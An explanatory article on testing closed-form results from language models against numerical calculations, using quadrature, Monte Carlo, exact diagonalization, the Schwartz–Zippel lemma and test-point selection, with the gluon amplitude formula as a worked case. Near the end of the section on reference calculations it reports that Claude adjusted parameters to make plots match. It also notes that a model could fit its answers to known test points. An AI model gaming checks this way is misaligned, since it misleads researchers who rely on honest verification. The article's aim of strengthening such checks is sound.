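# Numerical simulation as an independent check on analytic results produced by AI

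## Closed-form answers from language models and the calculations that can test them

An analytic result in physics or mathematics is an answer derived by manipulating symbols. It holds for a range of inputs, whereas a numerical result holds only for the input used in the computation. The most useful analytic results are closed forms, which are explicit formulas in named functions and constants that anyone can evaluate without redoing the original integral, sum or simulation. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, now produce research-level closed forms. The most common way to test such a formula is to compute the same quantity numerically and compare the two values.

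Schwartz (2026), in *BootLoops*, a description of a toolkit with which language models run exact calculations, uses a coin as his smallest example. Toss a coin n times and let k of the tosses come up heads. If nothing is known about the coin's bias x, the probability of that sequence is an average over all possible biases:

∫₀¹ xᵏ (1−x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dx = k! (n−k)! / (n+1)!

The left side is the area under a curve. The right side is the closed form, which takes a few multiplications to evaluate. For eight heads in ten tosses, it gives 1/495, or about 0.00202.

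Fields disagree about which functions count as named in a closed-form answer, so Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) had to choose a rule for HorizonMath, the benchmark of mostly unsolved problems they present in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*. They allow any finite expression made of rational and algebraic numbers, constants such as π and e, elementary functions such as the logarithm, and every special function that the Python library mpmath can evaluate. They rule out unevaluated integrals, infinite series and limits.

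### How a model reaches a formula, and how it goes wrong

A language model can derive a closed form from definitions or guess the general formula from worked cases. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes such a guess about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had worked out by hand the scattering amplitudes, which determine the probability of an interaction, for up to six gluons. This produced very complicated expressions, whose complexity grows faster than exponentially with the number of particles. GPT-5.2 Pro reduced them to much simpler ones and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal version of GPT-5.2 then reached the same formula and a proof in about twelve hours, and the authors confirmed analytically that the formula solves a standard recursion relation. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reported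 that the group needed another week to break down the solution, check the calculations by hand and write the paper.

A week of expert time is expensive, and reading is a poor way to catch an error when every later line follows correctly from it, because no contradiction appears to reveal it. A language model writes a derivation one fragment of text at a time, and its training rewards text that resembles correct mathematics. The output can therefore look "superficially flawless", in the words of *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), and still contain a fundamental mistake.

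In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 39 models 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics, each with a closed-form answer. One problem was to express a coupling strength in terms of two particle masses. GPT-5.6-Terra did not account for the Higgs field's nonstandard normalization in this problem and wrote the squared Higgs mass as 4λ²v² instead of 2λ²v², where λ and v are constants of the theory. Its final expression for the coupling had the correct form but was too large by a factor of √2.

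Experts can miss such errors too. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the debris of electron–positron collisions. The draft's central formula, on which every later result depended, was wrong because Claude had carried it over unmodified from a different physical system. Schwartz, a Harvard professor who chose the problem because he was confident he could do it himself, did not spot the error right away and needed hours to confirm it.

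Derivations by language models sometimes fail because of an unstated assumption. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) audits eight model-written proofs and traces every failure to a premise that the proof used without justification. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026) describes an error bound whose derivation assumed that a function's second derivative keeps one sign, then treated that derivative as a constant without saying so. A second language model does not reliably catch false derivations. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites tests in which model judges gave near-perfect scores to demonstrably false ones. It recommends taking verification from a source that the prover cannot satisfy by agreement, and a number from a separate calculation is one such source.

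The best models now give fewer wrong answers. Twelve of the 39 models that Liu and colleagues tested scored above 95 percent, and GPT-6.1-Sol answered all 75 problems correctly. But on average across the models, 7.2 percent of correct answers came with a flawed derivation. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct formula for a quantity that depends on a parameter λ, directly below a line that simplifies to the constant 2. A numerical check of the final formula would correctly pass it but would not detect the error in the line above.

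### The three parts of a numerical check

Every numerical check consists of code that evaluates the formula, a reference calculation that computes the same quantity without the formula, and a rule for comparing the two numbers. In HorizonMath, the model must return a Python function that evaluates its closed form. Wang and colleagues supply a reference value, which typically comes from numerical integration or a series expansion. The formula passes if the two values agree to 20 decimal digits, or to fewer where the reference has fewer verified digits.

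Both the code for the formula and the program that checks it can make the check unreliable. If the formula's code performs a numerical integration, the check compares the integral with itself, so HorizonMath has a language model screen each submission for numerical integration, root-finding and hard-coded constants. The code can also miscopy the formula, for example by dropping a bracket, so that a correct formula fails. Checking programs also have bugs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) discusses benchmarks of this type and mentions two problems that maintainers removed in July 2026 because the verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

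### Reference calculations and their errors

Quadrature is deterministic numerical integration. The program evaluates the integrand at chosen points, multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. For the coin, the integrand is x⁸(1−x)². Cutting the area under it into ten strips with straight tops gives 0.002014, about 0.3 percent below 1/495, and using twenty strips reduces the shortfall to 0.02 percent. This shortfall is truncation error, which comes from using finitely many points. As points are added, it shrinks quickly for smooth integrands and slowly for those with jumps or rapid oscillations, and a narrow spike can fall between the points and be missed. Many programs only estimate this error, though some, including one in the toolkit that Schwartz describes, compute a proven bound on it. A regular grid also becomes impractical in many dimensions, because ten points along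 each of twenty axes require 10²⁰ evaluations.

Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity by random sampling. To compute an integral, the program draws random points, evaluates the integrand at each and takes the average. The statistical error falls as one over the square root of the number of samples, whatever the number of dimensions, which is why people use the method for integrals over very many variables. Ten thousand random biases give the coin integral with a typical error of 1.2 percent, and a million reduce it to 0.12 percent, so each further correct digit requires a hundred times as many samples. The program usually estimates the error bar from the same samples, so if they miss an important region, the result and its error bar are both wrong.

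Exact diagonalization computes all energy levels of a small quantum system from its full Hamiltonian matrix, the table of numbers that encodes how the system's states affect one another. It involves no sampling, and for a finite system the only numerical error is rounding. The method is limited to small systems because a chain of L spins, each up or down, has 2ᴸ states. A laptop can handle the 4,096-row matrix for twelve spins, but the matrix for twenty spins has over a million rows and takes up about nine terabytes if the computer stores every entry. Small chains are often enough for a check. In *Bethe Ansatz with a Large Language Model*, Pozsgay and Vona (2026) used exact diagonalization to check spin-chain solutions derived by a language model, which took little time.

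Simulation codes imitate a process, step by step or event by event, and calculate the wanted quantity from the outcome. The reference in the collision project was EVENT2, an old Fortran program that generates simulated electron–positron collisions. Such a code can carry statistical error, error from a finite time step or grid spacing, and error from any physics it leaves out. The user can introduce more error when converting the raw output into a number to compare with the formula. Schwartz reports that Claude ran EVENT2 well but struggled with factors of 2 in the normalization and with the binning of histograms. A mismatch between formula and simulation may therefore come from a mistake in the comparison, even if the formula is correct.

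### Measuring the difference

If F is the value of the formula and R is the reference value, the absolute error is |F − R| and the relative error is |F − R| / |R|. The tolerance is the largest absolute or relative error that still counts as agreement. The choice between absolute and relative tolerance matters most when the numbers are small. For the coin, the right value is only 0.00202, so an absolute tolerance of 0.01 would accept a formula that gives twice that value, or one that gives zero. A relative tolerance of one percent would reject both. An absolute tolerance works better when the true value is zero or close to it, because dividing by such a small number makes harmless rounding look like disagreement.

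The number of digits a computer keeps limits how small a check's tolerance can be. Ordinary programs use double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits. Subtracting nearly equal numbers can destroy most of those digits, which is called cancellation error, and can make a correct formula fail the check. For example, (1 − cos x)/x² is close to 1/2 for small x, but at x = 10⁻⁸ a double-precision program rounds the cosine to exactly 1 and returns zero.

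Arbitrary-precision arithmetic lets the user choose the number of digits, but it is slower. With 40 digits, the same expression correctly evaluates to within 10⁻¹⁷ of 1/2. Repeating a calculation at two precisions is an easy way to detect rounding errors, since digits that change between the runs are unreliable. Ball arithmetic stores each number as a midpoint with a radius and carries a proven error bound through every step. None of these methods reduces the statistical error in a Monte Carlo reference value, so a reference with a one-percent error can check a formula only to within one percent, even if the formula is evaluated to a hundred digits.

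### Where testing is cheap, and where there is no test

The method is appealing because a formula can be much easier to test than to find. HorizonMath includes an integral from mathematical physics whose integrand contains complete elliptic integrals, a standard kind of special function. Numerical integration gives a value of about 1.77425, but the source of the problem gives no closed form. A few lines of code can evaluate a candidate, even though finding one may take insight. Schwartz makes the same point about Feynman integrals, the integrals over virtual particles that particle physicists need for their predictions. His toolkit has put thirty of them into closed form.

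*The Ramanujan Challenge For AI* (Ramanujan Machine Group, 2026) collects formulas for constants such as π and notes that candidate formulas of this kind can often be tested to thousands of digits. Proving them is a separate and often much harder task. One entry gives 4π²/85 as the value of an integral built from the roots of a polynomial that describes a knot. The group found this identity empirically and has no proof.

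Numerical checks take little computation, so it is practical to test intermediate steps as well as final answers. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) finds that numerical and symbolic checks of these steps can be light enough to run while the model is still writing, without a call to a second model. Its checks can reject a correct step if they test it out of context. For example, a program may reject √(x²) = x because the identity fails for negative x, even though the problem specified that x is positive.

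Some results cannot be checked against a reference calculation. A perturbation series, which expands an answer in powers of a small quantity, may diverge, so that adding terms eventually makes the sum less accurate. In a Monte Carlo sum, huge positive and negative contributions may nearly cancel, leaving an answer too small to distinguish from the noise. A quantum system may be too large to diagonalize. Pozsgay and Vona caution that an easy route like theirs might not always be available. In much of mathematics, there is also no number to compare, since a theorem may assert that an object exists or that a property holds in infinitely many cases. For that reason, *FrontierMath Erdős* argues that benchmarks built on easily checked answers cannot test most of research mathematics. In such cases, researchers rely on proof and analytic consistency tests, as the gluon group did when it substituted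 its formula into a recursion relation.

Where a reference does exist, how much an agreement shows depends on which points were checked, what tolerance was allowed, how independent the reference was, and who ran the check. The choice of points can alone decide whether a formula passes. The wrong formula 1/(n+1) matches the coin integral exactly for no heads and for all heads, but is 45 times too large for eight heads in ten tosses. A one-percent tolerance accepts a half-percent error at every point, whereas Schwartz accepts a Feynman integral only if the relative error stays below 10⁻³⁰. If the derivation and the reference code share the same misplaced factor of 2, they will agree at any tolerance. Who ran the check matters too, since Schwartz discovered partway through the collision project that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match.

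## What agreement at a few points proves

A numerical check tests several claims together: that the formula is right, that the reference calculation is right, that both programs work as intended, and that both compute the same quantity using the same conventions. If the two results differ by more than the numerical error, at least one of these claims is false. Agreement doesn't prove any of them, because a wrong formula can give the right value at the point tested, and two calculations can share a mistake.

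### What one mismatch refutes

Suppose a model solves the coin integral but writes n! in the denominator instead of (n+1)!. For eight heads in ten tosses, its formula gives 1/45, eleven times the true value of 1/495. Quadrature with twenty strips has an error of only 0.02 percent here, so this one comparison is enough to reject the formula, even if the formula matched at every other point tested.

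Judging a mismatch requires knowing the size of the numerical error. The Monte Carlo estimate from ten thousand random biases has a standard error of 1.2 percent, so a 3 percent mismatch is only 2.5 standard errors. A correct formula would produce a mismatch at least that large by chance about once in eighty checks. With a million samples, the same mismatch would be 25 standard errors, too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

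A mismatch also does not show which claim is wrong. The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that the physicist Alex Lupsasca gave ChatGPT a differential equation for the magnetic fields around pulsars. The model solved it in 11 minutes using an identity from an obscure 1950s Norwegian journal, but the answer contained a typo. That answer would have failed a numerical check, although the hard part of the solution was correct.

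### The Schwartz–Zippel lemma

For polynomials, a theorem puts a number on how much one random test point is worth. Let F be the formula and R the right answer, both polynomials in one or more variables, and let D = F − R. If F is wrong, D is not the zero polynomial, and the check passes only at points where D happens to vanish. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits how often this can happen. If D is a nonzero polynomial of degree d, and a program draws the value of each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S, then

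P(D = 0) ≤ d / |S|

where |S| is the number of elements in S. With one variable the reason is simple: a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so at most d of the values in S can be bad. For degree 20 and a million possible values, a wrong formula passes with a probability of at most 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000. A second independent draw brings this down to 1 in 2.5 billion.

With several variables, D can be zero at infinitely many points, as x − y is along the line x = y. The bound still holds, since two values drawn at random from a million coincide only about once in a million draws. It also holds for every wrong polynomial of the given degree, so the checker doesn't need to know how language models make mistakes. In one variable, agreement at enough points proves that the two sides are equal. If both have degree at most 20 and agree exactly at 21 different points, they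 are the same polynomial.

Most checks of AI-derived formulas violate at least one of the lemma's conditions. Closed forms usually contain logarithms, square roots or special functions, which have no degree to put into the bound. The function sin(πx) is zero at every integer, so a program that drew x from a million integers would always get zero, even though the function is not zero everywhere.

The lemma also requires test points to be drawn at random, but people often choose them beforehand, typically small integers or other values that make the reference easy to compute. For any twenty points fixed in advance, some nonzero polynomial of degree 20 vanishes at all of them, and a model with access to the points could fit its answer to them.

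Finally, the lemma is about exact equality, but floating-point programs test only whether a difference is small. If D = x²⁰ and x is drawn from a million evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, including 0, the difference is exactly zero at only one value. But with an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the wrong formula passes for every x below about 0.501, which is about half of the draws. Exact arithmetic, for instance with integers modulo a large prime, avoids the problem, but few quantities in physics allow it.

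### Why more digits stop helping

Outside the lemma's conditions, one can still estimate how much an agreement should raise confidence. Let p be the probability, before the check, that the formula is right. A wrong formula can agree with the reference by coincidence, with probability q, or because it shares its error with the reference, with probability c. If a right formula always agrees, and coincidence and shared error count as separate cases, Bayes' rule gives

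P(right given agreement) = p / (p + (1 − p)(q + c))

Suppose the formula is as likely to be right as wrong before the check, so p = 0.5. If the check requires agreement to thirty digits, as Schwartz does for Feynman integrals, the chance q that a wrong formula agrees by coincidence may be around 10⁻³⁰. Let c, the chance that a wrong formula agrees because both calculations contain the same error, be 0.02. This value is assumed; the true one depends on how much code and how many conventions the calculations share. The probability that the formula is right, given agreement, is then 0.5/0.51, or about 98 percent.

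| p | q | c | P(right given agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 89.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 97.1% |
| 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | 98.0% |
| 0.5 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.02 | 98.0% |
| 0.5 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.002 | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.02 | 84.7% |

The first few matching digits make the formula much more likely to be right. After that, the chance q that a wrong formula matches by coincidence is much smaller than the chance c that the reference shares its error. More digits then hardly change the sum q + c, so going from six to thirty adds almost nothing. However many digits agree, the odds that the formula is right cannot exceed the prior odds divided by c, which here is 50 to 1, or about 98 percent. Making the reference ten times less likely to share the error raises this limit to 99.8 percent. With the original c, a formula that starts with a one-in-ten chance of being right reaches only about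 85 percent.

The value of q is a guess about how wrong formulas behave. Estimating it from the number of matching digits assumes that wrong formulas give roughly random values, which is false for near-identities and for formulas that can return only a few different values.

### Four cases of the gluon formula, and every n

The gluon formula that GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured in February 2026 illustrates the difference between agreement in a few cases and truth in general. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) concerns collisions in which one gluon has negative helicity and all the others have positive helicity. Helicity is one of the two spin orientations that a massless particle can have. Physicists usually took the amplitude for such collisions to be zero at tree level, the simplest approximation. The standard argument chooses a reference vector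 in a way that requires dividing by certain products of the momenta. The argument fails when the momenta line up in what the paper calls the half-collinear regime, because those products are then zero. Real momenta in ordinary spacetime cannot line up this way, but complex momenta can, and so can real momenta in Klein space, which has two time dimensions.

Zero is correct away from this alignment. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) derives it by induction for every number of gluons, provided the momenta are generic. Randomly drawn momenta are generic with probability one, so a numerical check at random momenta would pass every time and miss the exception. People decided to look at the half-collinear regime, as Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) points out.

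The reference in this case was algebraic. The authors used the Berends–Giele recursion, which builds amplitudes for many particles from those for fewer and is equivalent to summing all the Feynman diagrams. After they removed some standard factors, the recursion gave expressions with 1, 2, 8 and 32 terms for three to six gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro's simpler versions hold in one region of the half-collinear regime, called R₁, where the negative-helicity gluon comes in and decays into all the others. Each is a short product, and the formula for n gluons continues the pattern:

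A(1…n) = (1/2ⁿ⁻²) ∏ₘ₌₂ⁿ⁻¹ [sg(m, m+1) + sg(1, 2…m)]

Each gluon here has a frequency ω and a position z. The symbol sg(i, j) is the sign, +1 or −1, of ωᵢωⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ), and 2…m stands for the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m.

For four gluons, the recursion gives ½[sg(2,3)sg(4,1) + sg(1,2)sg(3,4)], and the product formula gives ¼[sg(1,2) + sg(2,3)][sg(3,4) + sg(4,1)]. Let the three outgoing gluons each have frequency 1, with positions 0, 3 and 1. Momentum conservation then gives the incoming gluon a frequency of −3 and a position of 4/3. The signs are sg(1,2) = sg(2,3) = −1 and sg(3,4) = sg(4,1) = +1, so both expressions equal −1.

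This agreement is exact, but it is weak evidence because in R₁ the amplitude can only be −1, 0 or 1. If the outgoing positions are uniformly random and the frequencies all follow one distribution, the four-gluon amplitude takes each of these values a third of the time. A formula that always returned 1 would therefore pass a third of all checks, and computing the amplitude to more digits would not change that. Checking more points would help, since this formula would pass twenty independent checks only about once in 3.5 billion attempts. But a formula that was wrong only in a small part of the region could still pass all twenty.

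The simplification avoided this weakness because it was algebraic, so for three to six gluons the long and short expressions agree everywhere in R₁. The question remained open for seven or more gluons. Patterns that fit several cases sometimes fail in later ones. For example, if every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, one to five points divide the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, which suggests doubling, but six points give at most 31.

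GPT-5.2 Pro also had the four cases when it proposed the formula. A guess made to fit them will match them whether or not it holds for seven gluons. In the Bayesian formula this means q = 1 and c = 0, so the match leaves the probability at its prior value, p. The reason to take the guess seriously was its simplicity, with one more factor of the same kind for each added gluon, and that simplicity should be counted in the prior.

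### What the recursion and the proof added

The internal OpenAI model's proof closes the gap by putting the formula through the recursion with n left unspecified. It has three steps.

The recursion contains products of step functions, each equal to 1 or 0. Each product has one factor for every way of cutting the ordered list of outgoing gluons into a left and a right part. A factor is 0 if the positions of the two gluons next to the cut are in the same order as the average positions of the two parts. An identity about weighted averages shows that this happens for at least one cut, so the product is 0. The same holds for any run of two or more neighbouring outgoing gluons.

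The recursion also sums over all ways of splitting the outgoing list into consecutive blocks, of which there are 32 for seven gluons. Blocks of two or more gluons contribute zero, so only the split into single gluons survives, and the sum reduces to one product. Rewriting each remaining step function as a sign then turns this product into the conjectured formula.

None of this depends on n, so the result holds for any number of gluons, but only in R₁. The paper leaves a longer general formula for the rest of the half-collinear regime to later work.

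Guevara and colleagues also tested the formula against several identities that such amplitudes must satisfy. One is Weinberg's soft theorem, which determines how the amplitude behaves as the frequency of one gluon goes to zero. The identities relate amplitudes with different orderings and different numbers of gluons, so they test the formula beyond the four computed cases. But a formula that gave zero for every n would satisfy all of them, as would one that doubled every amplitude. The explicit cases rule out both, since the three-gluon amplitude is +1 or −1.

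The proof does not remove the risk of a shared error, because it starts from the same recursion as the four cases. If that recursion were wrong for half-collinear momenta, the cases, the formula and the proof would all agree and all be wrong. The three-gluon case gives some protection, because physicists already knew that amplitude. In *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry*, Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026) extended the gluon result to a theory with more symmetry and confirmed that their version reduces to the known three-particle formula. However, their paper builds on the general gluon formula and does not derive it independently.

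Brandhuber and colleagues also explain why the BCFW recursion, a standard method for computing tree amplitudes, would have been a misleading reference. Feynman's rules add a small imaginary term to each propagator, the factor for a particle travelling between two interactions. The recursion leaves this term out, which is usually harmless. But the whole single-minus amplitude comes from that term, so the recursion gives zero. A checker who compared the new formula with BCFW output would have found a clear mismatch, caused entirely by using the recursion where its derivation fails.

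The follow-up on gravitons, the hypothetical particles of quantum gravity, comes closer to having two separate derivations. In *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) first obtained a product formula from a symmetry of gravity, assuming that the symmetry's identities apply to these amplitudes and that the amplitude varies smoothly within the chosen region. They then derived a recursion from the Feynman rules without either assumption. For five gravitons, the recursion produces 44 terms, which reduce to the same product of three factors in the chosen region. They also derived the product formula from the recursion for every n. The two derivations share definitions and conventions, but a mistaken symmetry assumption would have produced a mismatch between them.

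Agreement at a single point is also stronger evidence here, because the graviton amplitude varies continuously. For four gravitons, suppose the outgoing ones each have frequency 1 and have positions 0, 1 and 5. The recursion's three-term expression gives ½(9 + 15 + 24) = 24, and the product formula gives (1 + 5) × 4 = 24. In this region both expressions are degree-four polynomials in the momentum components, which is close to the situation the Schwartz–Zippel lemma describes, so an unrelated formula would rarely give the same number.

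Given the gluon paper as context, GPT-5.2 Pro produced the graviton solution and a preliminary draft of the paper. According to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), much of the time between the two results went into confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing up, rather than generating the initial conjectures.

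## Choosing test points that expose wrong formulas

A test point can expose a wrong formula only if the formula gives a noticeably wrong value there. For example, the wrong coin formula 1/(n+1) gives the right value for no heads and for all heads, so only a case in between can expose it. A discriminating point is a test point at which the plausible wrong formulas differ from the right one by more than the tolerance.

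Nobody knows the right formula during a check, so the checker measures the gap between each wrong formula and the candidate, the formula under test. A gap of more than twice the tolerance is safe. The reference value may be off by up to the tolerance, and with a smaller gap, an error toward a wrong formula could let that formula pass.

### Writing likely mistakes as rival formulas

To find discriminating points, the checker first lists mistakes that the derivation could contain, such as a wrong sign, a factor of two, a wrong power, a dropped term, or an approximation for large or small values presented as exact. For each mistake, the checker writes a rival formula, which is the candidate with only that mistake added, and then evaluates the candidate and all the rivals at a proposed point. This takes very little computation because it doesn't need the reference calculation. If a rival's value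 is too close to the candidate's, the checker moves the point or adds another.

Software engineers use the same idea in mutation testing, where they plant small faults in a program and count how many the tests catch. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) recommends judging tests by the faults they detect, describing this as a much stronger signal than the share of the code they run.

The following integral makes a good example. It comes from a calculation of gravitational waves that Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026), in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, carried out with a language model:

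C(N) = ½ ∫₋₁¹ [1 − (−1)ᴺ cos(Nπt)] / (1 − t²) dt

Here N is a positive whole number. For any other N, the numerator would not vanish at t = ±1 and the integral would diverge. To solve it, split 1/(1 − t²) into ½[1/(1 − t) + 1/(1 + t)]. The two parts contribute equally, and substituting x = πN(1 − t) gives

C(N) = ½ ∫₀^(2πN) (1 − cos x)/x dx = ½ Cin(2πN)

The second integral defines Cin, a standard special function, and equals γ + ln(2πN) − Ci(2πN). Here γ ≈ 0.5772 is Euler's constant and Ci is the cosine integral, which oscillates and approaches zero as its argument grows. For large N, C(N) is therefore close to ½(γ + ln 2πN). Brenner and colleagues correctly use this expression as an approximation, but a model that gave it as the exact answer would be wrong.

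The table lists seven rivals and the relative error of each at four values of N.

| Mistake | Rival formula | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of two | Cin(2πN) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong power of N | ½ Cin(2πN²) | 0 | 22% | 49% | 66% |
| Half the argument | ½ Cin(πN) | 32% | 22% | 15% | 9.9% |
| Dropped γ | ½[ln 2πN − Ci(2πN)] | 24% | 19% | 12% | 8.2% |
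| Wrong sign before Ci | ½[γ + ln 2πN + Ci(2πN)] | 1.9% | 0.39% | 1.1×10⁻⁴ | 7.2×10⁻⁷ |
| Large-N form | ½(γ + ln 2πN) | 0.93% | 0.20% | 5.4×10⁻⁵ | 3.6×10⁻⁷ |
| Large-N form with one more term | ½[γ + ln 2πN + 1/(2πN)²] | 0.11% | 6.9×10⁻⁵ | 8.1×10⁻⁸ | 5.5×10⁻¹² |

The last three rivals have their largest errors at N = 1, the smallest value, but the wrong-power rival gives the correct result there because 1² = 1. At N = 2 every rival is off by at least 6.9×10⁻⁵, so a single check with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ rejects all seven. At N = 100 three of them would pass the same check.

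### How the point and the tolerance work together

Whether a check catches the large-N form depends on both N and the relative tolerance:

| Relative tolerance | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | passes | passes | passes |
| 0.1% | caught | passes | passes |
| 10⁻⁶ | caught | caught | passes |
| 10⁻⁸ | caught | caught | caught |

A check at N = 1 needs a reference value with only two or three correct digits, while a check at N = 100 needs about seven. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the wrong formula passes at every N from 63 upwards, so checking a thousand values in that range would not expose the error. Moving the test point to a smaller N is often easier than making the reference more accurate, especially when the reference is a Monte Carlo estimate.

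### Points that hide errors

Setting a parameter to 0 removes every term it multiplies, and setting it to 1 makes all its powers equal. Physicists often choose units in which the speed of light is 1, and a check in those units cannot detect a wrong power of it. Small whole numbers can also be special cases. With two particles, for instance, there are no terms that involve three at once, so a two-particle result wrongly extended to many particles would pass every two-particle test.

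Equal parameters hide mistakes too. If a = b, then a²b and ab² have the same value, and any term proportional to a − b disappears. Swapping two variables is an easy mistake to make in a long derivation, and a test can detect it only when their values differ.

Testing a formula only at whole numbers can remove its oscillating terms, as happens with C(N). For large z, Ci(z) is approximately (sin z)/z − (cos z)/z². At z = 2πN with N whole, the sine is zero and only the much smaller second term remains, so the large-N form looks very accurate. The original integral exists only for whole N, but the integral of (1 − cos x)/x from 0 to 2πN exists for every positive N. At N = 10.25 the sine is 1, and the large-N form is off by 0.33 percent, about sixty times its error at N = 10. A test at N = 10.25 checks the step from the second integral to the closed form, but the step from the original integral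 to the second still needs a test at whole N.

Test points near an extreme limit reveal few errors in a formula's smaller terms. Close enough to the limit, only the leading term matters, so any formula with the correct leading term passes. A limit is still useful for checking a formula against a known result.

Minimal inputs, extreme values and cases where all the numbers are equal can be the worst places to look for a mistake in a formula, because they often make terms vanish or coincide. The usual advice for testing programs is to include such inputs, because programs often fail on them when the programmer forgot to handle them. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), for example, prompts a model to include all three.

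### Asymmetric points in the angular-momentum tables

A formula can also be right in one region and wrong in another. This concern shaped the checks in the electronic version of *Quantum Theory Angular Momentum*, a standard physics handbook by Varshalovich, Moskalev and colleagues (2026). Niels Walet, who prepared the new version, used AI tools for several tasks, including generating code to verify equations. His programs rebuild the handbook's algebraic tables by computer algebra so that readers can check any entry.

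Many of the entries are 6j symbols, numbers that relate the different orders of adding three angular momenta. The formulas typically contain a square root. A factor that never changes sign can go under the root as its square, but a factor that changes sign must stay outside, because the square root of X² is |X|.

One of the simplest 6j symbols contains the factor

X = b(b+1) + c(c+1) − a(a+1)

where a, b and c are the sizes of three angular momenta. If all three equal 1, then X = 2 and the symbol is 1/6. If a = 2 and b = c = 1, then X = −2 and the symbol is again 1/6, because another sign in the formula flips as well. A program that wrongly moved X under the root would return the correct 1/6 in the first case and −1/6 in the second. When the three momenta have the same size j, X equals j(j+1), which is never negative. Tests at equal momenta would therefore never find this mistake, however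 many there were.

For this reason, the programs sample asymmetric points as well as symmetric ones. They compare each table formula with an independent implementation at many points, once for the original sum and once after regrouping it into the printed form. The second comparison matters because regrouping could put a factor on the wrong side of the root. All the entries agreed. A mistake with X is unlikely to have survived these tests, since they were designed to catch it.

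### Test points chosen by language models

In many projects, a language model chooses the test points. For *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a training set of more than 2,500 synthetic physics problems. A frontier model, a version of Google's Gemini, writes each problem and its solution and selects the test inputs. The model being trained must turn its answer into a Python function, which a grader compares with reference code. The grader typically uses five sets of inputs, or up to ten for hard problems, with an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

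Woodward and colleagues first drew the inputs at random. Many fell outside the physically allowed range, where a comparison tests how code handles odd inputs rather than the physics. They therefore told the model to stay within physical bounds. The prompt they print for the easier problems gives no guidance on which points within those bounds to prefer.

One of their problems asks for the ratio of two contracted photon propagators in d spacetime dimensions. The answer is d/(d − 1), which equals 4/3 at d = 4. A solution that used 3 in place of d − 1 would give d/3, which is also 4/3 at d = 4 but is wrong in every other dimension. Testing d = 3 as well would expose the error, since the correct formula gives 1.5 and the wrong one gives 1.

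The paper argues that its pipeline makes false positives very unlikely, because a flawed solution would have to match the reference by accident at every input. That argument is weaker for approximations and for formulas that fail in only one region, because their errors at different points are not independent. With an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the large-N form of C(N) passes at every N from 113 upwards. Testing it at five points in that range is therefore no more informative than testing it at one, but it would fail if the test set included N = 1.

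As a safeguard for the hard problems, Woodward and colleagues had language models grade how well the test cases verified the solution. GPT-5 did two of the three gradings and Gemini-3-Pro did one. A problem needed the top grade in all three, though the team could repair weak test cases. They found this step unnecessary for the easier problems. These grades are still models' opinions of the test points. Trying deliberately wrong formulas at those points and counting how many fail would measure the same thing directly.

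Varied test points can also expose faults in the reference. In one case, the reference code gave valid results at only some of the chosen inputs, so other models' answers failed the comparison even though their code was more complete.

### When the model that picks the points shares the solver's blind spots

A test point can expose a mistake that no one suspected when choosing it. Someone who has never thought about the sign of X might still try a = 2, b = c = 1, and the reference calculation would reveal the error. Tests are more likely to miss an error when the same false assumption leads to the formula and limits the choice of points. If a model's derivation assumes that the single-minus gluon amplitude is always zero, there would seem to be no reason to test the rare aligned momenta where it isn't.

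Using a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and it may not. *Tests as Prompt*, a 2025 benchmark of code generation, sorted the models' failures into seven types and found that every model had failures of every type, although the number of errors differed about tenfold between the best and worst models. These were programming errors, so the result may not carry over to derivations in physics.

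Models seem able to find an input that separates a wrong answer from a right one when they have a specific error to target. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) trained a model to write tests that a correct program passes and a given faulty program fails. In one example, three of 32 generated solutions to a difficult programming problem had passed all the public tests, and a single new test eliminated two of them. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, the models also knew the fault, because they received a description of each bug and the code that fixed it. The human testers received neither, which makes the comparison unequal, as the paper notes. Neither experiment shows that a model will think of an error that nobody has described to it.

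The harder task is therefore to produce the rival formulas. One option is to ask another model for wrong answers that pass the existing tests. *ATGen* (2025) does this for programs, and its prompt gives the example of code that adds two numbers correctly only when the first is below five. For formulas, the model would be asked for an expression that matches at all the current test points and fails elsewhere. Each expression it finds shows where to add another point.

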